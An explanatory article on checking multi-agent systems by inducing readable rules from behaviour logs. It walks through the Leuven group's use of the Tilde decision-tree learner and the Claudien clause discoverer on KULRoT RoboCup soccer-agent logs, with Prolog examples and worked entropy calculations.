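# Checking multi-agent systems against designers' intentions with logical decision trees learned from observed behaviour

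## What is being checked, and why start from behaviour?

Inductive verification and validation is a method for checking software. A learning program examines records of what the software did and produces readable rules that describe its behaviour. The software's developers then compare those rules with what they meant to build. Researchers at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven in Belgium proposed the method in the late 1990s for systems in which several programs act together. They tried it on their own system, KULRoT, a team of soccer-playing programs for the RoboCup competition's simulator league. In that league, a central program called the soccer server simulates the field, the ball and the players' bodies. Each player is a separate program that receives messages about what it can see and hear, and sends back commands such as a turn.

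*Inductive Verification and Validation of the KULRoT RoboCup Team* (Driessens, Jacobs and colleagues, 1999) gives several reasons why such players are hard to check. Their goal, to "play good football", has no formal definition, so nobody can check the code against it line by line. Each player works from incomplete and partly incorrect data about the field. The game also runs in real time, so an otherwise sensible decision may be bad if it comes too late.

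The players that the group built for RoboCup-98 show how these difficulties accumulate. A player stored each object's last seen position, speed and direction, and used them to estimate where the object would be next. The estimate was wrong whenever the object changed course. The player ignored anyone whose team or number it could not make out, which limited its long-range view. Even when it worked out the correct moment to intercept the ball, it succeeded in only 63% of attempts, which the group attributed to errors in the ball's estimated speed and location. To choose an action, it compared weighted values, such as how free the goal was or how long the ball had been out of sight. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better settings from the more successful ones, tuned the weights using the results of simulated games. Predicting a player's conduct by reading such weights seems very hard. The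 checking experiments used an earlier and much simpler version of the players, but the group's general complaint that programming a single agent is difficult, and verifying that it behaves as designed is harder still, applies to that version too.

### Verification and validation

Here, an agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in the same environment. *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) stresses that an agent decides for itself what to pursue, and concludes that anyone who checks it must understand why it chose a course of action. For a soccer-playing agent, the checker needs to know both where it ran and where it thought the ball was when it started running.

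Verification means checking that a system does what its specification says, while validation means checking that it does what its users and designers want. The IEEE Standards Association, which publishes a standard on the subject, makes the same distinction between conformity to requirements and fitness for intended use. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions in 1984, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

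A system can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose a specification requires a player who has the ball far from the opponents' goal to pass to the nearest teammate. The program does this every time, so verification succeeds. But the nearest teammate often has an opponent standing in front of him, and the team keeps losing the ball. The designers wanted to keep possession, but their rule does not achieve it. Comparing the program with the rule cannot reveal this problem, because the program follows the rule.

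People who work on these checks have not always distinguished verification from validation. *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation of KBS* (Lydiard, 1992) discussed the confusion that unclear terminology had caused in work on knowledge-based systems, which are programs that reason from a store of facts and rules. Driessens and colleagues also use the two terms together, and count a system as partly verified or validated once the learned rules agree with the expert's wishes. However, their work includes both kinds of check. They had at least one requirement definite enough to verify, which was that a moving player should always be heading either for the ball or back to its own part of the field. Where no such requirement existed, the designers could only validate the rules by comparing them with their own idea of good play.

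### Deduction and induction

A deductive check starts from a specification and tests whether the program is consistent with it. By the late 1990s, researchers had begun to adapt deductive methods for knowledge-based systems to multi-agent systems. Driessens and colleagues objected that most of these methods assume that the agents act on a knowledge base and that somebody can specify how it should behave. This does not hold for many multi-agent systems, where the intention may be something like "play good football", which a prover cannot use as a specification.

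Induction instead starts from examples of what the program did and derives general statements about what it does. Together, these statements form a partial specification, which covers only the behaviour shown in the examples. The designers can read this description of their system and judge whether it is what they wanted, without first writing down everything they want. The description may also include behaviour that nobody would have thought to ask about.

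Statements learned from observed behaviour are not certain to be true. In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) point out that induction gives no such guarantee. Their paper, *Inductive Logic Programming*, surveys the field from which the Leuven method comes. In one example, an expedition reports a creature, Tweety, that has wings and a beak. An ornithologist who knows that birds have both will guess that Tweety is a bird. The guess explains the evidence, but further evidence could refute it, for instance if Tweety turned out to be made of plastic. The bolder guess that Tweety is a vulture would explain the same evidence. Observations alone therefore do not single out one hypothesis, so an induced statement needs another kind of support. Muggleton and De Raedt consider two kinds, probability and restrictions on the language in which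 hypotheses may be stated.

The same thing happens with soccer logs. If every player who had the ball near the opponents' goal during a game took a shot, the log fits the rule "players shoot when they have the ball near the goal". If the goalkeeper also never left his line, the log fits "players shoot when they have the ball near the goal and the goalkeeper is on his line" equally well. Distinguishing the two rules would require a game in which he left it. A deductive proof could settle the matter for all games at once, but it would need formal descriptions of both the requirement and the program.

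Luc De Raedt, a co-author of the 1994 survey, presented the idea of checking by induction in an invited talk at EUROVAV'97, a symposium on validating and verifying knowledge-based systems held in Leuven in June 1997. The online computer-science bibliography dblp lists the talk as "Machine Learning for Verification and Validation" (*EUROVAV 1997*, 1997), but the later Leuven papers cite it as "Using ILP for verification, validation and testing of knowledge based systems". ILP stands for inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which the examples, background knowledge and results are all statements in logic.

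Jacobs, Driessens and De Raedt extended the proposal to multi-agent systems in *Inductive verification and validation of multi agent systems* (1998), which they presented at a workshop in Trento that June. In the workshop's proceedings, it appears beside a paper on model checking, a deductive technique that searches a system's possible states for violations of a stated requirement. The abstract of a second paper by the same three authors, *Using ILP-systems for verification and validation of multi-agent systems* (1998), calls this a less common application of ILP, since most others aim at prediction or new knowledge. It also reports that they had tested the approach in the RoboCup domain. The KULRoT paper, from RoboCup-98, was published in print in 1999. It calls the approach novel but acknowledges William Cohen as a forerunner, since he had used ILP in 1994 to recover software specifications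 from examples of a program's inputs and outputs.

### The method as a loop

Driessens and colleagues describe a procedure that the checker repeats, which one can set out in six steps.

1. Log the behaviour. Each KULRoT player recorded its beliefs about the field together with its latest action. It did so at regular intervals, and not only when it acted, so that the designers could also ask why a player sometimes did nothing. One such record is a snapshot.
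2. Supply background knowledge. These are definitions from which the learner can derive further facts about a snapshot, for instance that the ball is in the penalty area. They may include concepts that the players' own code never uses.
3. Pose a learning task. If the designers want to know which situations lead to which actions, the task is predictive: the learner has to find rules that assign each snapshot to the right action. If they want to know what generally holds in the snapshots, the task is descriptive, and the learner looks for regularities without any action to predict.
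4. Run the learner. The Leuven group used a system named Tilde, which builds decision trees, for prediction, and one named Claudien, which finds if-then regularities, for description.
5. Have the designers read the rules and compare them with what they intended.
6. Revise the program where the two differ, then start again with a fresh log.

The loop is not specific to soccer. For a program that diagnoses faults or diseases, the log would contain symptoms and the program's diagnoses. The revision can also be automated. The authors mention Krust, a system by Susan Craw that starts from examples of desired behaviour and repairs a knowledge base where its behaviour differs from them. A designer who found a discrepancy in step 5 could write a few such examples and let Krust propose the repair.

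The learning is automatic, but people make most of the decisions around it. They choose what to log and which concepts to define, and the learner cannot express rules about concepts outside that vocabulary. The procedure ends when the human expert is satisfied with the learned rules, not when a numerical criterion is met, so two experts with different ideas of good football could stop at different programs.

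### Facts, variables, queries and rules

The Leuven group wrote its snapshots and definitions in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements. The simplest statement is a fact. Here are some of the facts from a snapshot that Driessens and colleagues print, with the coordinates rounded:

```
player(my, 1, -43.91, 5.17, 3352).
player(other, 10, 14.24, 15.19, 2748).
player(other, 11, 0.0, 0.0, 0).
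ball(-33.73, 10.01, 3352).
mynumber(5).
rctime(3352).
moveto(-33.73, 10.01).
actiontime(3352).
```

Player 5 wrote this record at step 3352 of the simulation. It had seen teammate 1 and the ball at that step. It had last seen opponent 10 at step 2748, about a minute earlier at a tenth of a second per step. The zeros for opponent 11 presumably mean that player 5 had not seen it at all. Player 5's action was to move to where it believed the ball was. The record describes the field as the player perceived it, so the ball may have been somewhere else.

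A variable stands for an unspecified value. Prolog variables start with a capital letter, so `ball(X, Y, C)` means that the agent last saw the ball at some point X, Y at some time C.

A query is a question put to a snapshot. The query `player(my, N, X, Y, 3352)` amounts to asking whether the agent saw any team mate at step 3352. The Prolog system searches the facts for values that fit, finds N = 1 with the coordinates above, and answers yes. If no fact fitted, the answer would be no. Queries can also join several conditions:

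```
rctime(C), ball(X, Y, C)
```

The comma means "and", and the variable C must take the same value in both places, so the query succeeds only if the agent saw the ball at the moment it wrote the record. In this snapshot C is 3352 in both places, so the query succeeds. The same query works on every other snapshot, whatever the time and wherever the ball was. Without variables, the checker would need a separate condition for each step of the game.

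A rule defines something new in terms of what the snapshot already contains. This one comes from the background knowledge for KULRoT, with the variables renamed and the time of the sighting added:

```
action(movetoball) :- validtime, moveto(TargetX, TargetY), ball(BallX, BallY, Time),
                      distance(TargetX, TargetY, BallX, BallY, Gap), Gap =< 5.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The agent's action counts as moving to the ball if the time is valid, the agent moved towards some target point, it has a record of where it last saw the ball, and those two points are at most 5 units apart. The paper does not define `validtime`, which presumably tests whether the logged action is recent enough to belong to the logged situation. In the snapshot above, the two points coincide, so the last condition holds and the system derives `action(movetoball)`.

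This step makes the results much easier to read. A designer can compare "moved to the ball" with a plan, but can do little with the information that player 5 moved to the point (-33.73, 10.01). The person doing the checking chooses the margin, here 5 units, to allow for noise on the field and the ball's movement. A player who ran to a spot 4 units from the ball for a different reason would get the same label, and any rule learned from the log would treat the two cases as the same.

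## How does a program learn a readable tree from logs?

The Leuven group used a program called Tilde to learn which situations lead to which actions. Tilde produces a decision tree made of yes/no questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which names an action. To find the action for a snapshot, one starts at the top question, the root, and follows the answers down. Most of Tilde comes from C4.5, a well-known tree learner by Ross Quinlan, and *ILP turns 20* (Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues, 2011) describes C4.5 as a special case of Tilde. The difference is that each question in C4.5 compares one column of a table with a value, while each question in Tilde is a logical query, which may contain variables, run on the snapshot.

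### Each snapshot as a small database

In *How to Upgrade Propositional Learners to First Order Logic*, Van Laer and De Raedt (2000) use drawings with varying numbers of triangles, circles and other shapes to explain the problem with tables. A table has a fixed number of columns, so someone must set a maximum number of shapes and leave cells empty for drawings with fewer. The shapes have no natural order, but the table has to list them in one, so the same drawing can appear as many different rows. Each relation, such as "inside", needs a column for every pair of shapes.

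Soccer is an easier case because there are always 22 numbered players. Even so, a tree that checks one column at a time may need ten tests, one for each teammate, to express the condition "some teammate is nearer the ball than I am".

Tilde avoids the table by treating each example as its own small database of facts. ILP researchers call this setting learning from interpretations. In logic, an interpretation specifies what is true and what is false. Here, the facts in the database are true and everything else counts as false. All the snapshots share the background knowledge. For instance, the definition of `action(movetoball)` given earlier is stored in one file, and Prolog applies it to each snapshot in turn.

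Counting unlisted facts as false can cause errors. *Clausal Discovery* (De Raedt and Dehaspe, 1997) gives the example of two birds, one black and one of unknown colour. A learner that treats the list as complete will conclude that the second bird is not black. This mostly does no harm in the KULRoT logs, because a snapshot lists what the player believed, and a missing fact means that the player had no such belief. But the coordinates (0, 0) can cause errors, because they stand for a player never observed, as *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations* (Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues, 2000), which used the soccer logs as test data, confirms, and they are also the centre of the field. A definition of "opponent near the centre" that ignored the time of the sighting would wrongly include opponents not yet observed at the start of every game.

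Blockeel and colleagues' formal statement of the learning task has three inputs:

- a set C of classes, which here are the names of the actions;
- a set E of examples, each of them a pair (e, c), where e is a set of facts and c is its class;
- background knowledge B.

The learner has to find a set of rules H such that, for every pair (e, c) in E,

```
H ∧ e ∧ B ⊨ c
H ∧ e ∧ B ⊭ c'     for every other class c' in C
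```

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "logically implies". So the rules, the facts of the snapshot and the shared definitions must together imply the action the player took and no other. A perfect solution rarely exists for real logs, so Tilde usually learns rules that give the right action for most snapshots.

The statement includes the assumption that an example's class depends only on that example. This matters for checking when a player's program stores what it did a second ago and uses it to choose an action, but the log leaves it out. Two snapshots may then contain the same facts but different actions, and no rule can distinguish them. The log's designer therefore has to include any internal state that may affect the choice.

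In return, the learner can test each snapshot separately. In the older and more common ILP setting, an example is a single statement whose truth may depend on another example. For instance, "d is a member of the list [e, d, c, b]" may depend on "d is a member of the list [d, c, b]". Testing one example may then involve the whole data set. Blockeel and colleagues show that when examples are independent, Tilde's running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, as long as the tree and the questions stay the same.

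### Growing a tree from ten snapshots

Here is an invented log, reduced to three conditions that the learner can test and the action that the player took.

| Snapshot | Sees the ball | Ball last seen in own area | Opponent within 5 units | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | movetoball |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | movetoball |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | movetoball |
| 4 | yes | no | no | watch_ball |
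| 5 | yes | no | no | watch_ball |
| 6 | no | yes | no | search_ball |
| 7 | no | yes | no | search_ball |
| 8 | no | no | no | search_ball |
| 9 | no | no | no | search_ball |
| 10 | no | no | no | search_ball |

Tilde starts with all ten snapshots in one group and generates a list of candidate questions. It tries every candidate on every snapshot, which divides the group in two, and measures how far the division helps to predict the action. The measure is entropy. It is high when a group contains a mixture of actions and zero when all its snapshots have the same one. If p is the share of an action in the group, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the actions. Half of the ten snapshots are searches, three are moves to the ball and two are watches, so before any split the entropy is

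```
0.5 × 1  +  0.3 × 1.737  +  0.2 × 2.322  =  1.485 bits
```

The question "does the player see the ball?" sends snapshots 1 to 5 to the "yes" side. That side has three moves and two watches, so its entropy is 0.971 bits. Every snapshot on the "no" side is a search, so that side's entropy is zero. Each side holds half of the log, so the weighted average entropy is 0.485 bits. The gain is 1.485 minus 0.485, or 1 bit.

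By default, Tilde then divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which depends only on the sizes of the two groups. The result is the gain ratio. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, so the ratio here is also 1. The three candidates compare as follows.

| Question | Entropy after the split | Gain | Entropy of the split itself | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the ball? | 0.485 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
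| Ball last seen in own area? | 0.971 | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.515 |
| Opponent within 5 units? | 1.292 | 0.194 | 0.469 | 0.413 |

The question about seeing the ball scores highest. The last row shows a side effect of the ratio. The question about the opponent picks out a single snapshot, perhaps by coincidence, and gains less than a fifth of a bit, but the split is so uneven that its entropy is small, and dividing by it more than doubles the score. The user can guard against this by setting a minimum number of snapshots per leaf. A minimum of two would exclude this question.

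Tilde now treats each side as a new problem. The "no" side contains only searches, so it becomes a leaf. On the "yes" side, the question whether the ball is in the player's own area separates the three moves from the two watches completely. The finished tree is:

```
seeball ?
+--yes: ball_in_my_area ?
|       +--yes: movetoball   [3 / 3]
|       +--no:  watch_ball   [2 / 2]
+--no:  search_ball          [5 / 5]
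```

The brackets give the number of snapshots whose logged action matches the leaf, followed by the number that reached it. Dividing the first by the second gives the leaf accuracy. On a larger log, few leaves are perfectly accurate. Tilde stops splitting a group when it contains only one action or when no permitted question would help, and then labels the leaf with the most common action. It picks the best question for each group and never revises that choice, so it can miss a smaller tree that starts with a less promising question.

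After growing the tree, Tilde prunes it with C4.5's methods. *The ACE Data Mining System* (Blockeel, Dehaspe and colleagues, 2009), the manual for the software package that contains Tilde, describes two of them. Error-based pruning estimates how often the tree would be wrong on new cases and cuts branches to keep that error rate low. Safe pruning replaces any branch whose leaves all predict the same action with a single leaf, which doesn't change the tree's predictions.

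Safe pruning does not change the tree's predictions, but it can hide a fault from designers who are checking the system. Suppose that two neighbouring leaves both name `watch_ball`, one correct for 99 of 100 snapshots and the other for 55 of 100. Safe pruning merges them into a single leaf that is correct for 154 of 200, and the tree no longer shows the condition under which the player behaves erratically. The manual documents a setting that turns safe pruning off and another that lists the snapshots in each leaf. Both seem worth using when the aim is to find faults.

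### What variables add

The questions in the tree above contain no variables, and C4.5 could have learned it from the table. The manual's running example needs more. It describes five machines, some of which have worn parts:

- machine 1 has a worn gear and a worn engine, and goes back to the manufacturer;
- machine 2 has no worn parts and is in order;
- machine 3 has a worn gear, which a mechanic can fix;
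- machine 4 has a worn engine and goes back;
- machine 5 has a worn gear and a worn chain, which a mechanic can fix.

The background knowledge lists gears, wheels and chains as replaceable, and engines and control units as not replaceable. Tilde's tree for these data is:

```
worn(X) ?
+--yes: not_replaceable(X) ?
|       +--yes: sendback
|       +--no:  fix
+--no:  ok
```

A variable X in a question means "is there some X such that...". The root therefore means "is there a worn part?", and the question below it is about the same X. For machine 1, if Prolog first tries the gear as X, the condition fails because the gear is worn but replaceable. Prolog then tries the engine, which is worn and not replaceable, so the answer is yes and the machine goes back. The second question therefore means "is there a worn part that is not replaceable?"

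Tilde runs each question in conjunction with all the questions above it that received the answer "yes". Blockeel and colleagues call this inherited part the associated query of that point in the tree. The query `not_replaceable(X)` needs it because the background knowledge lists the engine as not replaceable whatever the state of the machine. On its own, the query would succeed for all five machines and would not distinguish between them.

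The same device works for the soccer players. Here is an invented tree for a player who sees the ball in his own area:

```
nearer_teammate(X) ?
+--yes: unmarked(X) ?
|       +--yes: moveback
|       +--no:  watch_ball
+--no:  movetoball
```

If a teammate is nearer the ball and has no opponent close to him, the player leaves the ball to him and returns to his own position. If there are nearer teammates but opponents are marking all of them, the player waits. If nobody is nearer, he goes for the ball himself. The tree mentions no shirt numbers, so it applies to every member of the team and to any arrangement of players.

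The variable X may appear anywhere below the "yes" answer to the question that introduced it, but not below the "no" answer. "No" at the root means there is no nearer teammate, so `unmarked(X)` there would refer to a teammate who does not exist. To test a condition on some other teammate there, Tilde has to introduce a new variable.

A tree of this kind translates directly into Prolog rules, and Tilde prints them alongside the tree by default:

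```
class(moveback)   :- nearer_teammate(X), unmarked(X), !.
class(watch_ball) :- nearer_teammate(X), !.
class(movetoball).
```

The exclamation mark is Prolog's "cut". Here it means that once a rule succeeds, Prolog ignores the rules after it, so their order affects what they mean. The middle rule has the player watch the ball when a teammate is nearer, but it applies only if opponents are marking every nearer teammate, because the rule above it handles the case where one is unmarked. A designer who checks the rules one at a time, or copies one into a report without those above it, will misread them. This mistake is less likely with the tree, because the path to each leaf shows the answers that lead there.

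Blockeel and colleagues report that they used a very simple set of questions without variables for the soccer data, which matched how the people working with the data had used it until then. The queries behind the questions did contain variables. For instance, Prolog uses the positions of the player and the ball to work out whether the player has the ball. But the person who wrote the background knowledge had decided in advance which relations to look at. A designer who suspects that marking matters can define "a nearer teammate is unmarked" as a single condition. Variables in the tree itself are useful when nobody has thought of that combination.

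### Declaring which questions the learner may use

Tilde takes its candidate questions from declarations that the user writes, the language bias. For the players in the last example, they could look like this:

```
rmode(1: seeball).
rmode(1: ball_in_my_area).
rmode(2: nearer_teammate(-X)).
rmode(2: unmarked(+X)).
```

The number limits how many times a question may occur on any path from the root to a leaf. A minus sign before a variable introduces a new variable, a plus sign requires an existing one, and `+-` allows either. The root has no variables yet, so only the first three declarations supply candidate questions there. Below the "yes" answer to `nearer_teammate(X)`, `unmarked(X)` is also available.

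The refinement operator applies these declarations. It takes the query associated with a node in the tree and returns all the permitted longer versions of it. Tilde scores each version, and whatever the best-scoring one adds to the old query becomes the new question.

The user can also give each argument a type, so that Tilde only shares a variable between arguments of the same type. Nearly everything in a KULRoT snapshot is a number, including shirt numbers, coordinates and times, so without types Tilde could use the same variable for a player's number and a time. For numerical conditions, such as the distance to the ball, Tilde can collect the values that occur in the data and try some of them as thresholds. The designers can then compare the distance at which the players change their behaviour with the distance in the code.

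The declarations must also leave out some facts, such as the player's own command, which each snapshot contains (for instance, `moveto(-33.73, 10.01)`). If the user permitted a question about the command, Tilde could build a tree with excellent leaf accuracies that would be useless to the designers, because it would show only that the player moves to the ball when he has given a command to move to the ball.

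Growing a tree one question at a time has a weakness specific to questions with variables. Suppose the declarations contain the basic questions `teammate(X)` and `nearer_ball(X)` instead of the ready-made `nearer_teammate(X)`. Every snapshot contains a teammate, so the answer to `teammate(X)` is always "yes". The question separates nothing, so its gain is zero and Tilde will not select it. But Tilde can test whether a teammate X is nearer the ball only after `teammate(X)` has introduced X, so it never reaches the useful question.

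The remedy is lookahead. The user adds a declaration such as

```
lookahead(teammate(X), nearer_ball(X)).
```

and whenever Tilde considers `teammate(X)`, it also considers the two conditions together as a single question. The pair can have a high gain although its first half has none. Blockeel and colleagues note that researchers generally found lookahead of marginal value for ordinary decision trees, and that it matters much more when questions can introduce variables.

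Lookahead and declarations that allow many questions both slow learning. According to Blockeel and colleagues, learning time is proportional to N × n × t × c, where N is the number of examples, n the number of nodes in the tree, t the average number of questions tried at each node and c the average time needed to run one. Longer queries usually have more possible extensions, so t tends to rise as the tree gets deeper. In the worst case, c grows exponentially with the length of the query. A checker therefore has some reason to start with a few questions and add more if the tree is uninformative.

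### Finding regularities with Claudien

Claudien, the Leuven group's descriptive learner, needs no labels on the snapshots. It looks for regularities in the form of clauses, a kind of if-then rule. When all the conditions in the "if" part hold, at least one of the alternatives in the "then" part must also hold. An empty "then" part means that the conditions never occur together.

Driessens and colleagues illustrate this with a single example made up of four facts: An is human, Paul is human, An is female and Paul is male. Claudien returns four clauses:

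```
human(X) if female(X)
human(X) if male(X)
false if male(X) and female(X)
male(X) or female(X) if human(X)
```

The search moves from general statements to more specific ones. Claudien keeps a queue of candidate clauses and tests each one by looking for a counterexample, a case where the conditions hold and none of the alternatives does. "Nothing is male" fails because Paul is male. Claudien then adds more specific versions to the queue, including "nothing is both male and female", which has no counterexample and is added to the result. Claudien need not refine this clause further, because anything more specific, such as "no human is both male and female", follows from it. "Every human is male" fails because An is human but not male, and it succeeds once "or female" is added as an alternative.

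Claudien examines all the clauses that the user permits, except those it can rule out without testing. This differs from Tilde, which commits itself to one question at each point. Because the validity of one clause does not depend on any other, several computers can also share the search. The price is a large number of candidates. The user describes them in a template, which for the ten-snapshot log could be:

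```
1-1: [action(movetoball), action(watch_ball), action(search_ball)]
<--
0-len: [seeball, ball_in_my_area, haveball]
```

The template allows exactly one action in the "then" part and any subset of the three conditions, including none, in the "if" part. This gives 3 × 8 = 24 possible clauses. With ten conditions, there would be 3 × 1,024 = 3,072.

A clause can also be valid only because its conditions never occur. In an example by De Raedt and Dehaspe, the only bird on record is a white swan, so "everything black is a swan" is valid because the record contains nothing black. Similarly, the clause "a player shoots if he has the ball in the opponents' penalty area" would be valid for the log of a soccer game in which nobody ever had the ball there. Designers who intended that behaviour could easily mistake the clause for confirmation. Claudien has an option that excludes clauses whose conditions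 never occur, and it would be useful to switch it on when checking a system.

So far, a single counterexample is enough to reject a clause. This is too strict for noisy data, so De Raedt and Dehaspe let the user accept clauses above a chosen accuracy, which they define in two ways. Local accuracy is the share of individual cases meeting the clause's conditions for which the conclusion also holds. Global accuracy is the share of whole examples in which the clause holds for every case. Take the clause "the player has seen X within the last second if X is a teammate", and two snapshots with ten teammates each. In one snapshot the player has recently seen all ten, and in the other he has seen nine. The local accuracy is 19 out of 20, or 95%, while the global accuracy is one out of two, or 50%. Someone who reads "accuracy 95%" next to a learned rule therefore needs to know which measure was used.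 They also report each clause's coverage, the number of cases or examples to which it applies, so that the user can tell a rule based on thousands of cases from one based on three.

### Which learner suits which check

The choice between a tree and Claudien depends first on whether the designers' question is about an action. A tree is the right choice for "What makes the player go back to his own area?", where going back is the action to predict. Claudien is the better choice for a question with no action to predict, such as "Do two players ever disagree about where a third one is?"

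Each snapshot ends up in exactly one leaf of a tree, so the leaves cover the whole log without overlapping, and the designers can go through them one by one. Claudien's clauses may overlap, leave some situations uncovered, and contradict each other when the accuracy threshold is below 100%. There may also be a great many of them. De Raedt and Dehaspe concede that only an expert in the field can judge whether a discovered clause is interesting, and that there is no measure for judging clauses as simple as a classifier's percentage of correct predictions.

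But a tree contains only the conditions needed to tell the actions apart. Suppose a player moves to the ball only when it is in his area, and in the logged game those were also the times when no teammate was nearer. Either condition would separate the snapshots equally well, so Tilde uses one and leaves out the other. Claudien can report both regularities if the template permits them. A designer who intended one condition but sees only the other in the tree might suspect a fault, whereas seeing both would show that the log cannot settle which one the player follows.

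The two learners can also be combined. Suppose 100 snapshots reach a leaf, 70 with one action and 30 with another. The plain tree shows only the more common action and the figures 70 and 100. With its threshold at 25%, Claudien can report a rule for each action, so the designers learn what the player did in the other 30 cases. Driessens and colleagues used Claudien this way on one leaf of a soccer tree. Later versions of Tilde can print the share of every action in each leaf, which gives much the same information.

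De Raedt and Dehaspe also applied Claudien to a task closer to ordinary software checking. They ran it on traces of a program's execution to recover loop invariants, which are statements that hold each time the program goes round a loop. Programmers use loop invariants to prove programs correct, so statements induced from behaviour can help with a deductive check.

### The software since then

Tilde became part of ACE, a package of relational learning programs from Leuven. The ACE manual is dated 9 March 2009, and the latest dated item in KU Leuven's *ACE Documentation* is a 2006 conference paper on approximating lookahead with less computation. This suggests that active development of Tilde ended long ago, although neither document contains an announcement of this.

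Muggleton and colleagues, reviewing the field up to 2011, report that much of the work in its second decade combined logical rules with probabilities, which suits agents whose behaviour is regular but not perfectly so. They also criticise the habit, inherited from Prolog, of testing only whether at least one suitable object exists. Counts and averages are sometimes more useful. In soccer, for example, whether three opponents are nearer the ball may matter more than whether one is. The field was slow to adopt such conditions. ACE gained them in an extension that builds forests, which are collections of trees whose predictions the program combines. A forest may predict better than a single tree, but a designer can hardly read it.

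The checking method can use tree learners other than Tilde. Van Laer and De Raedt described a general way to turn a learner that works on tables into one that works on sets of facts. The learner keeps its original search and scoring, but it tests logical conditions instead of comparing a column with a value, and added declarations limit which conditions it may try. They expected this to work for virtually any learner that produces symbolic rules or trees, so a team checking its agents this way today could adapt a tree learner that is still maintained.

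## What did the trees reveal about the soccer players?

The trees revealed one fault. A player that saw the ball outside its own area was normally supposed to stay put and watch it, but about a quarter of the time it ran back to its home position. Driessens and colleagues traced this to a counter in the players' program. They replaced the counter with a different rule, and the inconsistency almost disappeared in a second tree learned from a new log.

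### One game, eleven logs

The preliminary players used in the experiment did not predict where the ball or the other players would be, and they chose their actions by a much simpler procedure than the group's later RoboCup-98 team. All eleven ran the same program and differed only in the area of the field they covered, which depended on their shirt number. The goalkeeper was an exception in the RoboCup-98 team, but it is unclear whether this was also true in the preliminary version.

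The players shared a program, so the group merged their logs into one data set. It held about 17,000 snapshots (14 megabytes) from a single ten-minute test game, or roughly 1,500 per player, one every 0.4 seconds. A player's situation changes little in that time, so successive snapshots are largely repetitive. For example, 15 snapshots of a player shooting may come from only a few shots.

Merging the logs can hide a fault that affects only one player. Each player supplies only about an eleventh of the snapshots, so the fault could look like a little noise in a large leaf. Learning a separate tree for each player, or allowing the tree to test the shirt number, would make such a fault easier to see.

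In a later test, Blockeel and colleagues ran Tilde on increasingly large portions of a soccer log of 88,594 snapshots. They got the same tree every time they used 20,000 snapshots or more. With 10,000 they got a simpler tree, which their domain expert found less informative. The log from the ten-minute game, with 17,000 snapshots, falls between these sizes, so it may have been only just large enough, although results from one log may not apply to the other. Learning from 20,000 snapshots took about 74 minutes on a 100 MHz workstation, and learning from the full log took 14 hours. A team with such a machine could therefore log, learn and revise a few times a day at most.

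### What a snapshot contains

Blockeel and colleagues print a snapshot from the larger log that shows how much of the field a player might not know about. These are some of its facts, with the numbers rounded:

```
begin(model(e71)).
player(my, 2, -34.40, 1.01, 362).
player(my, 5, -31.55, 18.99, 362).
player(my, 11, -10.19, 14.47, 18).
player(other, 2, 0.0, 0.0, 0).
player(other, 6, -9.91, 2.68, 362).
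player(other, 10, 0.45, 11.43, 158).
ball(-32.50, 0.81, 362).
mynumber(5).
rctime(362).
turn(137.49).
actiontime(362).
end(model(e71)).
```

Player 5 wrote this record at step 362, about 36 seconds into the game. It then saw the ball, four teammates and one opponent. It had last seen teammate 11 at step 18, over half a minute earlier, and it had never seen five of the eleven opponents. The ball was about 18 units from player 5 and 2 units from teammate 2. Player 5 turned 137 degrees, which Blockeel and colleagues explain as turning towards the ball.

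The two times at the end are `rctime`, the time of the record, and `actiontime`, the time of the action. Comparing `rctime` with the time in a `player` or `ball` fact gives the age of that information. If `actiontime` is much earlier than `rctime`, the player acted in an earlier situation, and the learner should not treat the action as a response to the present one.

The preliminary players also logged the value of a counter called the bucket, which this snapshot lacks. The program lowered the counter in every cycle of reading input and sending output. When it reached zero, the program sent the player home and reset the counter. This was presumably meant to stop players from drifting out of position.

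Because a snapshot records what the player believed, a tree for single players tests only how a player decides given its beliefs. If a player is wrong about where the ball is and runs to where it thinks the ball is, its snapshot still counts as a correct move to the ball. Every leaf can therefore look perfect even if the player perceives the field wrongly. To look for such faults, the group compared the beliefs of different players in a separate experiment.

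### From commands to actions

The actions in the log were already more abstract than the commands that players send to the soccer server. For example, `shoottogoal` includes calculating where and how hard to kick. But `moveto` and `turn` were logged with plain numbers, so the group used background knowledge to translate them into named actions.

Some translations only renamed a command. A player looking for the ball always gave the command `turn(85)`, so the group renamed it `search_ball`. They could identify searches by this number because they had written the program. Someone checking another team's players without seeing their code would have to infer which turns were searches, and might do so by checking that the player did not see the ball. The rule "players who do not see the ball search for it" would then be true by definition, so learning it would not test anything.

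Other translations combined the command with other facts in the snapshot. For example, a `moveto` whose target lay within 5 units of the ball's last known position became `movetoball`. The group ended up with nine labels for a player's action: `search_ball`, `watch_ball`, `moveto`, `movetoball`, `moveback`, `shoottogoal`, `passto`, `passtobuddy` and `none`.

Some of these labels stood for actions the players should never take. The design allowed a player to move only to the ball or back home, so a plain `moveto`, which meant a move to some other destination, should not have occurred. The group kept the label to detect violations. Without it, such a move would either have received one of the approved labels or been left out of the data, and the tree would have matched the design whatever the players did.

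If the checkers widened the margin from 5 units to 15, more runs would count as moves to the ball and fewer as violations, so a wider margin favours the program. Learning the tree again with a narrower margin would show how much the result depends on the margin's width.

By contrast, Driessens and colleagues dropped `none`, the label for doing nothing. Many snapshots had this label, which the group attributed to delay in processing the input rather than to the situation on the field. The first tree classifies 12,732 snapshots, so dropping the label removed roughly 4,300, a quarter of the log.

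The explanation is plausible, but they report no test of it. They had chosen to log at regular intervals partly to find out why players sometimes did nothing, and these snapshots could have helped them do so. If players fell behind mainly when they saw many objects at once, for instance, that would be a serious fault in a real-time game. A tree with only two classes, acting and not acting, would have been an easy way to test this. If inaction did not depend on the situation, Tilde should find no question that predicts it.

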